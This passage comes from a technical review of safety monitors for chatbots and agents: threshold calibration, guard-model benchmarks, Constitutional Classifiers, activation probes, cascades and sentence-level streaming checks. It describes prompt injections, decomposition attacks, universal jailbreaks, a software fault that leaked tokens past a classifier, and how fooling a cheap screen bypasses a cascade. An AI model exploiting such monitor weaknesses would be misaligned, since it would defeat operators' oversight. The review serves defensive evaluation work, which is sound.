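where ε is the target false-positive rate. It then picks the accepted threshold that flags the most. With 999 acceptable answers and a target of 5%, the threshold may flag 49 of them. With 99 it may flag only 4, and with fewer than 19 no threshold qualifies. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 acceptable answers.

CRC keeps the false-positive rate at or below the target on average across the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the rate for one particular set can still be higher. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, which keeps the rate within the target for all but a small, chosen share of possible calibration sets. This rule needs more data and catches fewer harmful answers.

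In tests on harmful conversations, the false-positive rate stayed under control, but recall depended on the classifier. A classifier fine-tuned on FineHarm, one of the datasets, caught nearly all the harmful answers in it. Llama Guard caught less than 80% of the harmful answers in conversations where people had tried to provoke an Anthropic model. CRC did about as well as a more complex statistical method, but no threshold rule can make up for a score that doesn't separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

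The tests also support using a separate monitor. To detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems without running a second model, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the external monitor with the probabilities that the generating model had assigned to its own words. At a false-positive rate of about 30%, recall fell from over 90% to around 50%. It is unknown whether the gap would be as large for toxicity, since a model can assign high probabilities to the words of an insult.

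### Catch rates on the misuse benchmark

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) compares monitors at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%. Its benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email and web search. It covers two attacks, neither of which involves toxic language. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page or email it reads.

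| Monitor | Decomposition attacks caught | Prompt injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, its own policy | 83.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama Guard 4, the benchmark's policy | 89.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 69.3% | 24.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B, shown only the agent's latest message | 80.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B, shown the whole conversation | 95.3% | 99.7% |

The Gemma rows show results for a general-purpose Google model prompted to judge the agent's latest action. Gemma also wrote most of the text in the transcripts, which might have helped it, but a general-purpose Qwen model did equally well with the same prompts.

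The guard models did badly on prompt injections because their policies have no category for an agent obeying an instruction that its user never gave. But giving Llama Guard 4 a new policy hardly helped, so its training seems to matter more than the policy in its prompt. Rewriting a guard's policy may therefore not be enough to enforce an unusual definition of toxicity.

The wording of the question mattered just as much for the general model. When asked about the intent of the whole conversation, Gemma gave the top score to 63% of harmless transcripts in the injection test. Each of those transcripts contained a malicious instruction that the agent had ignored. A toxicity monitor could make the same mistake by flagging a polite answer because the user was abusive, so its prompt should ask only about the answer.

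A monitor can detect an attack but flag it at the wrong time. In the decomposition test, the guards' first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the end of the task in at best 27% to 46% of cases. For the monitors the researchers examined, most of the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that had not yet harmed anyone.

A 10% false-positive rate is very high for a chatbot that blocks flagged answers, because it would block one in ten acceptable answers. Pramod and colleagues used this rate because few of their main prompted monitors had any workable threshold at 2%.

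### Why the rate in use can differ from the target

A threshold calibrated on a small sample can miss its target false-positive rate, even on new data from the same source. Pramod and colleagues set thresholds for a 10% rate using 58 harmless transcripts, then tested them on 525 others from that source. The prompted monitors' actual rates ranged from 1.3% to 13%.

Some monitors can't reach the target because their scores are too coarse. In the decomposition test, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts, while a threshold of 10 flagged none but caught only 55% of the attacks. Averaging several scores, or reading probabilities instead of written numbers, lets the operator set the threshold more precisely.

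The false-alarm rate also changes when the traffic differs from the calibration set. The researchers tested this with transcripts in which a user built up to something harmful and the agent refused at the first harmful step. At thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts, the guard models flagged 30% to 36% of these. The content before the refusal triggered the flags, not the refusal itself. A chatbot whose users are more hostile than those in the calibration set could therefore have several times as many false alarms as planned.

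Long conversations also raise the chance of a false alarm if the operator calibrates on single answers. With a false-positive rate of 1% per answer, a conversation of 20 acceptable answers has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this by treating each conversation as one case, which is flagged if the score crosses the threshold at any point.

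### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented external monitor for a commercial chatbot comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how it works and how it performed on a sample of real traffic. It targeted dangerous knowledge, chiefly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, rather than toxicity. The researchers wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safety training on almost every question in a field.

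The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining school chemistry is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers of each kind. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, combined them with known jailbreaks, and fine-tuned two classifiers on the results and on a large pool of harmless text. One classifier checks the user's input, and the other checks the output as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway.

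The first prototype was robust but unusable. Participants in a bug bounty spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. One attack seemed to succeed until the researchers traced it to a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the output. Even an accurate monitor is no use if the surrounding software doesn't act on its verdict. (Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a participant in a bug bounty did find one universal jailbreak of the first-generation system.)

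To reduce false alarms, the researchers greatly expanded the list of harmless content and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also reset the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives within fixed limits on two public datasets. On everyday multi-turn conversations, for instance, the classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate.

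The new version of the classifiers protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the research, reports that the share of successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic has since built a cheaper successor, Constitutional Classifiers++.

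These results don't show how well checking answers works on its own. On a sample of prompts from the bug bounty, 14% of attacks succeeded against safety training alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The researchers did not report a result for the output classifier alone in this comparison, so it might also have caught many of the attacks that the input classifier stopped.

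The rise in refusals also comes from a small sample. It amounts to about 19 of 5,000 conversations, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions. False alarms would probably be harder to keep this low with a toxicity monitor. Few people ask a chatbot about chemical weapons, so a classifier can ignore most traffic by topic, whereas an insult can appear in an answer about anything.

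The researchers also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, using instructions alone, step-by-step reasoning or 32 examples. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more attacks than any of these, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. But on the misuse benchmark, prompted general models outperformed the guard models. The results probably differ because Anthropic trained its classifiers for exactly the harm it tested, while Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard were trained on a different list of harms from the benchmark's.

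### False alarms on text about minority groups

The main objection to toxicity classifiers is that they wrongly flag harmless text by or about minority groups, as Perspective did with text in African-American English. Abusive comments often mention these groups, so a classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which classifiers wrongly flagged harmless text more often when it contained words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jewish".

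In 2021, Welbl and colleagues combined several methods to make a language model less toxic. As they applied the methods more strongly, human raters considered a growing share of the texts that still got high toxicity scores from Perspective to be harmless. For one detoxified model, 30.2% of the high-scoring texts contained the word "gay". Detoxification also reduced the models' ability to predict African-American English more than white-aligned English, and text about women more than text about men.

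Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in three modern guard models. They tested the guards on web sentences that mentioned people's gender or origin and had set off at least one of four filters used to clean training data. The table shows how often each guard flagged these sentences.

| Guard model | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
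|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The sentences about each group were different and some deserved a flag, so these are not false-positive rates. One of the four filters was a list of sexual words, which matched 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people, so the guards may have been reacting to sexual content rather than to the group. Two students who reviewed 500 of the sentences would have kept 91.3% of those the guards flagged, but the sample deliberately included many disputed cases. The students were also deciding what to remove from training data, not what a chatbot may say to a user.

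Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed the difference in content by changing only the name of the group. They asked four general models to classify 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a hate-speech test, each with versions for seven groups. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group. When the researchers compared only identical sentences, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves and which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

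The larger bias was in the opposite direction, with two of the four models missing hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In their explanations, these models often described the hatred as personal dislike of an individual, but they labelled the same words hate speech when the target was transgender people. Adding a definition of hate speech that named sex as a protected characteristic didn't clearly reduce the gap. A monitor can therefore both flag harmless text about women and miss abuse of them.

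The evidence suggests that guard models still flag text about some minorities more often, but it does not suggest that the group's name is the cause. Wang and Song tested general models rather than guards, and neither study used chatbot answers. The concern about reclaimed slurs is better supported and matters to users who want a chatbot to write in their own community's language.

Operators can run the missing test by taking acceptable answers from their own chatbot, swapping the group names and comparing the monitor's scores. They should also measure false positives for each group separately, because an overall target can hide a large difference between groups. If 6% of acceptable answers mention a particular group, a monitor could flag 20% of those and 4% of the rest and still meet an overall target of 5%. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce those false alarms, but the monitor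 would miss more toxic answers. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* proposes a narrower remedy, in which the monitor learns written exceptions for harmless cases without retraining the model.

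## Cheaper monitors: activation probes and two-stage screening

The first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, because separate language models also had to read the traffic. Developers have since found two ways to reduce this cost. An activation probe uses numbers that the chatbot already computes while writing, so no other model has to read the text. A cascade, or two-stage screen, runs a cheap monitor on everything and passes only suspicious text to an expensive one. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ combines the two.

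### How a probe turns activations into a score

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for the token, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Activations depend on all the text up to that point, so the word "idiot" has different activations in an insult than in the title of a novel.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If *h* is the list for one token, *θ* the list of weights and *b* the constant, the token's score is *θ·h + b*. For example, if a tiny model's three activations for a token are 2, −1 and 4, and the probe has weights 0.5, 1 and 0.25 and a constant of −0.5, the score is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. To train the probe, developers run labelled text through the model and adjust the probe's weights, leaving the model unchanged, until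 toxic examples tend to score high and acceptable ones low.

An answer may have hundreds of tokens, so the probe needs a rule for combining their scores. The rolling probe uses the highest average over any 16 consecutive tokens:

score = maxᵢ (1/16) Σ (*θ·hₜ + b*), summed from t = i to t = i + 15

Averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens prevents a single word from triggering an alarm. In a polite answer about Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, the last word of the title might score 8 and the 15 tokens around it −2 each, for an average of about −1.4. An abusive passage in which every token scores 3 averages 3. The probe uses the highest window average rather than the average of the whole answer, so one abusive sentence still gives a long, otherwise polite answer a high score.

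This rule could miss toxic text, because insults are often shorter than 16 tokens. If each token of a three-token insult scores 8 and the 13 tokens around it each score −2, the average is just below zero. The tokens after an insult may also score high, since their activations depend on what came before, which would raise the average. An operator should test this on short insults before relying on it.

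### Between self-monitoring and an external monitor

Like self-monitoring, a probe uses the writing model's own computation, but it doesn't prompt the model to judge its draft. The model therefore can't rate the draft leniently or repeat an insult while explaining why it is toxic. The verdict depends on weights fitted to external labels, as with a trained external monitor, so a probe can flag an answer that the model would approve if asked.

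A probe can only use distinctions that the activations contain. If a model processes a regional slur exactly like an ordinary noun, no probe can separate the two. The operator also needs access to the activations. A company that runs its own model has this, but one that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text.

### Probes compared with text monitors

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared four probes with two monitors that read text, using answers Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave to jailbreak prompts. The probes read 5,120 activations per token from one of the model's layers and learned from 20,000 labelled answers. One text monitor was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the same examples. The other was the 4-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which they used as released.

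The rolling probe needed far less computation than either text monitor but separated harmful from safe answers slightly less well.

| Monitor | AUROC, whole answers | Harmful answers caught during writing | Safe answers flagged during writing | Operations per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 4.5 million |
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% | 2.3 million |
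| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% | 10,000 |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% | 9.1 million |
| Fine-tuned Qwen 7B | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16.3% | 7.0 trillion |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.996 | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3.4 trillion |

(The mean probe averages the activations of all tokens, the last-token probe uses only the final one, and the attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.)

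Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as many operations as the rolling probe, mainly because it is much larger. A monitor performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and the probe has about 5,000 parameters, while Qwen3Guard has 4 billion. By the same rule, the 32-billion-parameter model needs about 28 trillion operations to process an exchange of this length. Qwen3Guard therefore adds about 12% to that computation, and the probe adds almost nothing.

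The difference in accuracy would be larger in use than the AUROC scores suggest. When Guan and colleagues set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on whole answers, the rolling probe and the fine-tuned Qwen model both caught 92.8% of harmful answers. But the probe wrongly flagged 6.8% of the safe answers (about 33), while the Qwen model flagged only 0.2% (about one). The probe's false-positive rate was so far above 1% partly because the researchers had only 51 safe answers for setting the threshold, so a single false alarm was already 2%.

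The rolling probe did better when the monitors scored answers while they were being generated. It had the lowest false-positive rate of the six monitors and caught nearly as many harmful answers as Qwen3Guard. The false-positive comparison is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the test included only 172 safe answers. The probe flagged three of them and Qwen3Guard flagged ten.

The judge model labelled an answer harmful only if it gave usable help with a harmful request, so none of these figures measures toxicity. An answer that merely insulted the user would have counted as safe.

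### When another model has to re-read the text

A probe works only with the model it was made for, because the same position in another model's list of activations means something different. If a different model wrote the answer, the software has to run the text through the model the probe was made for to get the activations. With a 32-billion-parameter model, that takes about eight times as much computation as running Qwen3Guard.

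Guan and colleagues tested this arrangement on answers from two smaller models, and accuracy also fell. The rolling probe's AUROC was 0.962 on answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.887 on answers from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, compared with 0.978 and 0.916 for Qwen3Guard. The mean probe, which had the highest AUROC of the four probes on the large model's own answers, fell to 0.844 and 0.784. The experiments on blocking and rewriting flagged answers also used re-reading, so they don't demonstrate the saving.

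An operator who replaces the chatbot's model therefore needs a new probe. Training one takes little compute, and the operator can reuse the labelled text, but the new probe needs its own threshold and test.

### Reusing the model's last layer

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic measured how large a separate classifier must be to match a probe (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, 2025). Their monitors screened for requests for help with biological weapons and read only the user's prompt. The separate classifiers cost between 0.6% and 25% as much to run as the large model they protected.

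The best probes performed better than the classifier with 2% overhead and worse than the one with 9%. A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier, since one dangerous sentence has little effect on the average of a long prompt. Guan and colleagues' mean probe did much better, perhaps because their exchanges averaged only about 440 tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues also combined probing with self-monitoring. They added a question asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, then read the model's activations at the end of the question instead of its reply. This worked about as well as the best probe without a question, but took more computation because the model had to process the extra text.

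A more accurate option was to copy the model's last layer and retrain the copy as a classifier. The copy reuses the output of the layers below, so it adds only one layer of computation. It performed about as well as the separate classifier that used 25% as much computation as the main model. The researchers estimated that the copy used about 4%, but this figure is illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' designs secret. Retraining as many as 16 layers brought no clear improvement. If an operator's probe makes too many mistakes, a retrained last layer may therefore be a better next step than a separate guard model.

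### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade can save computation because nearly all traffic is harmless, so running a compute-intensive monitor on all of it would be mostly wasted effort. For example, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol would break OpenAI's harassment policy.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as

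total cost = cost of the screen + *f* × cost of the expensive monitor

where *f* is the share of harmless traffic that the screen passes on. Suppose a probe costs 0.1% as much as the chatbot, the expensive monitor costs 25%, and the probe passes on 5% of traffic. The total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 1.35%, instead of 25%. In the researchers' tests, cascades with a probe or a retrained layer as the screen cost less than a tenth as much as running the strongest classifier on everything, with little loss of accuracy.

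The operator can set the screen's threshold low, because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block a user's answer. Setting it too high is more damaging, because toxic answers that the screen misses never reach the stronger monitor. If the screen flags 95% of toxic answers and the stronger monitor catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. A user who learns how to fool the screen also avoids the stronger monitor. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this, but their tests did not include attacks designed for these monitors.

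A cascade can also be more accurate than the expensive monitor alone. The system blocks an answer only if both monitors flag it, so the screen prevents some of the expensive monitor's false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues saw a small improvement in accuracy at some settings, which they attribute to the two monitors making different mistakes.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt its defence against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic changed the system in three steps and measured the cost and refusal rate after each one.

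They first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in batches of tokens with the prompt still in its context. The system then needed about 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

The researchers then added a cascade. A model about a third the size of the main classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it on. This version cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier alone, but much of the saving came from a newer model and more efficient software, which had made the main classifier about three times cheaper. The screen accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it still had to read everything. The cascade formula gives the same share. If the main classifier costs 1 unit, the total is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units, of which the screen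 uses 0.33.

Replacing the screening model with a probe removed most of that compute. In the final version, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The formula now gives about 0.055 units, an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving Sharma and colleagues report. The final version uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

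| Version | Cost relative to the original design | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small model as the screen | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as the screen | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the original design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the final version would add less than 1%.

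The final version's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month in which it scored real traffic without blocking anything. Sharma and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers. But they measured only 0.073% when they tested the original design themselves, and both intermediate versions refused fewer queries than the final one. The probe's clear benefit is therefore that it needs little compute, and these figures don't show a similarly clear reduction in false alarms.

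The final version also had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, defined as attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. It had one in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade. These counts are too small to show that the final version is more robust, but there is no sign that the probe made it less robust.

### How Anthropic trained the probe

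The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ has to score an answer before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same polite paragraph and only one ends in abuse. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards the middle, because it is labelled harmful in one example and harmless in the other.

Sharma and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight in training to the points where the probe's score is highest. The probe then receives almost no penalty for a low score on a polite opening, even if the answer later turns abusive. It receives a large penalty for a high score anywhere in an acceptable answer, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to stop the answer.

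Like the rolling probe, this one averages scores over 16 tokens during training. In use, it keeps a running average in which older tokens count for less and less, so it only has to store one number instead of the last 16 scores.

The probe reads activations from every layer of the model, and versions that used fewer layers let more attacks through. Even with all layers, it needs little compute. Sharma and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

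On a fixed collection of past attacks, an earlier probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well alone as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless science questions, which is a good reason to let a probe escalate an exchange rather than refuse it. After escalation, the final system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the probe's scores agree less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores agree with each other.

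### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also uses small classifiers to decide what a more expensive monitor reads. According to its GPT-5.6 card, they check whether a conversation concerns biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, the text goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that decides which threat category, if any, an answer falls into and blocks high-risk answers. For Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models, some of the classifiers read activations. OpenAI trains these separately for each model, as the results on re-reading would suggest.

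On deliberately difficult examples, the whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. These are recall figures, so they don't show how often the system stopped legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement about a later model whose safeguards build on GPT-5.6's, warns that the extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

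Anthropic's screen looks for a rare subject and passes 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. A toxicity screen might pass on more, because toxicity can occur on any topic and the screen would have to respond to tone in every conversation.

### Steering word choice with the same signal

A model's activations can also help to prevent toxic text, so that there is less to block or regenerate. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, describe a method called SASA. It uses about two million human-labelled comments to find a linear boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the model's own activations. Before the model picks each token, the software tests the likely candidates and measures how far each would place the text on the non-toxic side of the boundary. It then changes the probabilities according to the formula

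new probabilities = softmax(*z* + *βm*)

Here *z* is the model's original score for each candidate, and *m* is the candidate's distance from the boundary, rescaled so that the values add up to 1. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and *β* sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a sentence begins "You are such an", and the model gives "idiot" a score of 3 and "optimist" a score of 2, making "idiot" about 2.7 times as likely as "optimist". If *m* is 0.02 for "idiot" and 0.10 for "optimist", a *β* of 50 raises the scores to 4 and 7, and "optimist" becomes about 20 times as likely as "idiot".

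Ko and colleagues tested SASA on the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, using the older measure of toxicity probability, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. SASA reduced this probability from 89.2% to 17.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 97.4% to 44.7% for Llama 2 7B without safety training. The researchers suggest that safety training makes the boundary between toxic and non-toxic text clearer in a model's activations. If so, SASA would work best on safety-trained models, which most chatbots already use.

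Steering added little time for Llama 2, whose test run took 3.1 hours instead of 2.9. The greater drawback was reduced fluency, measured by perplexity, or how poorly a larger model predicts the text. At the strongest setting, Llama 2's perplexity rose from 5.3 to 7.2 on the hardest prompts and from 5.1 to 7.6 on non-toxic ones. Unlike a probe that only raises alarms, which leaves unflagged answers unchanged, SASA can change the wording of any answer, including the great majority that would not have been toxic.

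The toxicity figures may also be too favourable, because the evaluation is partly circular. SASA's boundary comes from a Jigsaw dataset, and Ko and colleagues scored the results with Jigsaw's Perspective. The tests also used continuations of at most 20 tokens, much shorter than most chatbot answers.

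## Checking after the answer is complete or while it is written

Probes and two-stage screens use little enough compute to run repeatedly, so an operator can check an answer once at the end, after every sentence or after every token. A later check can use more context but gives toxic text more time to reach the user. The studies comparing these schedules measure harmful answers in general, so their figures are only a rough guide to toxicity.

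### Full answers, sentences and tokens

Suppose a chatbot's answer has 16 sentences of ten tokens each, and the fifth sentence insults the user.

| | Full-answer check | Sentence check | Token check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text available to the monitor | All 16 sentences | The first five sentences | Everything up to the insulting word |
| What the user has read, if the software holds text back until it passes | Nothing | Four polite sentences | Everything before the insulting word |
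| What the user has read, if the software shows text at once | The whole answer | The insult and perhaps part of the next sentence | The insulting word and perhaps a few more |
| Text written for nothing after the insult | 11 sentences | About one sentence at most | A few tokens at most |
| Checks on a good answer of the same length | 1 | 16 | 160 |

Context matters because acceptable answers can contain toxic words. An answer about workplace bullying might quote the message "You are a worthless idiot" and then explain why no manager should send it. A monitor that checks the whole answer can take the explanation into account, but the explanation hasn't been written yet if the monitor has to classify the answer at the word "idiot".

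Checking an answer while it is being written saves the computation needed to finish a bad one. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a guard model that checks after every sentence. Depending on the test set, it stopped harmful answers after 5% to 27% of their tokens, which saved between 64 and 451 tokens per harmful answer. This saving matters little in ordinary use, where few answers are harmful. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, saving 451 tokens on it averages less than half a token per answer, while the extra checks run on all 1,000.

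Those checks repeat a lot of computation if the monitor starts from the beginning each time. For the 16-sentence answer, it would process 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 tokens instead of 160. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard avoids this by keeping its earlier computation and processing only the newest token. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the streaming version's running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. Resubmitting the growing answer to the generative version every 32 tokens takes much longer, and the gap widens as the answer gets longer.

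### Pausing for a check or checking in parallel

A buffer holds text that the chatbot has written but the user can't see yet. It matters more for toxicity than for dangerous help, because an insult does its harm as soon as the user reads it, while a monitor that stops burglary instructions after one sentence still withholds most of them. A buffer also lets the software rewrite a bad passage before the user sees it, as the CARE method does.

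SentGuard, the guard model from Yu and colleagues' study, has 4 billion parameters and works with a buffer of about one sentence. When the chatbot finishes a sentence, the guard checks the answer so far, and the software shows the new sentence only if the answer passes. During the check, the chatbot writes the next sentence into the buffer.

Yu and colleagues estimated how much time is saved if the chatbot keeps writing during each check instead of pausing. Their average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds (ms). If the chatbot pauses, the checks add 16 × 36 = 576 ms. If it keeps writing, they add only 36 ms, because only the last check runs after the writing is finished.

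Parallel checking works this well only if a chunk takes longer to write than to check. At 160 tokens per second, ten tokens take 62.5 ms to write, so a 36 ms check finishes before the next chunk is ready. At 320 tokens per second, they take about 31 ms, so the guard falls slightly further behind with each chunk and the total delay rises to 102.5 ms.

Like parallel checking, a full-answer check adds only 36 ms. But if the software holds the answer back until the check ends, the user sees nothing while the chatbot writes. The table applies Yu and colleagues' figures to a chatbot that writes 80 tokens per second and leaves out the time the chatbot needs to process the request.

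| Schedule | First text appears after | Whole answer appears after |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.01 seconds | 2.00 seconds |
| Full answer, held back | 2.04 seconds | 2.04 seconds |
| Each sentence, with pauses | 0.16 seconds | 2.58 seconds |
| Each sentence, in parallel | 0.16 seconds | 2.04 seconds |

Parallel checking saves the user more waiting time as answers get longer. If the answer were ten times as long, the user would wait about 20 seconds to see any text with a full-answer check, but would still see the first text after 0.16 seconds with a sentence check.

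These timings come from a simulation that replayed stored answers, so a live service may be slower. Some sentences have only two or three words and take less time to write than to check. Checks may also have to wait when the guard is busy, and if the guard shares a processor with the chatbot, each check slows the writing.

### How early SentGuard detects harm

Most guard models are trained on complete answers rather than partial ones. Yu and colleagues therefore trained SentGuard on 62,000 full and partial conversations, cutting the partial ones at the end of a sentence. They made more of these cuts near the first unsafe sentence so that the guard would learn where an answer turns harmful. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, SentGuard caught 88.7% of harmful answers within two sentences, compared with 61.3% when it was trained on full answers alone.

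Yu and colleagues then compared SentGuard with other guards and with two general models that newer versions have since surpassed. They used four public test sets and their own, StreamSafe, whose answers include the chatbot's reasoning. The table gives averages across the test sets.

| Monitor | Harmful answers caught within two sentences | Safe answers wrongly flagged at any point | F1 on full answers | F1 on full answers, without StreamSafe |
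|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard 4B | 90.5% | 7.4% | 88.7 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, generative | 77.9% | 18.5% | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming | 69.6% | 9.3% | – | – |
| WildGuard 7B | 80.1% | 22.3% | 88.3 | 86.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.7% | 22.9% | 81.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 58.1% | 11.5% | 80.6 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% | 86.1 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.6% | 9.0% | 78.7 | 76.5 |

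SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. It also led in early detection outside StreamSafe, catching 90.7% within two sentences on the four public test sets, compared with 84.7% for the next best monitor.

SentGuard's narrow lead on full answers depends on its score of 98.7 on StreamSafe, a test set built in the same way as SentGuard's training data. Without StreamSafe, it falls slightly behind both WildGuard and the generative Qwen3Guard. An operator who can wait for the whole answer therefore has no clear reason to prefer SentGuard for accuracy, although it is about half the size of those guards.

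A model can judge complete answers well but struggle with partial ones. GPT-5.5 scored 86.1 on full answers, not far behind the best guards, but it caught only two-thirds of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged more than one safe answer in six. Yu and colleagues gave the general models no examples, so better instructions might help.

The two-sentence figure is counted from the start of the answer, not from the first harmful sentence. If an answer turns harmful in its fourth sentence and a monitor flags it in the first, the test counts this as a success, even though nothing harmful had been written yet.

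### How false alarms accumulate

False alarms add up over repeated checks on one answer, as they do over a long conversation. If a monitor wrongly flags a share *p* of good answers at each check, and its errors are independent, then the share it wrongly stops over *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each check has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 16 checks wrongly stop about 7.7% of good answers (1 − 0.995¹⁶). Checking all 160 tokens with the same false-positive rate would wrongly stop about 55%.

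In practice, errors are not independent, because each check covers most of the same text as the one before. If the monitor wrongly flags a quoted insult at the third sentence, it may do so again at the fourth and fifth, but the software can stop the answer only once. The errors are therefore concentrated in fewer answers, and the share of answers wrongly stopped is lower than the formula predicts. SentGuard's measured rate of 7.41% is close to 7.7% only by coincidence, because the 0.5% error rate per check is an example and Yu and colleagues don't report the actual figure for SentGuard.

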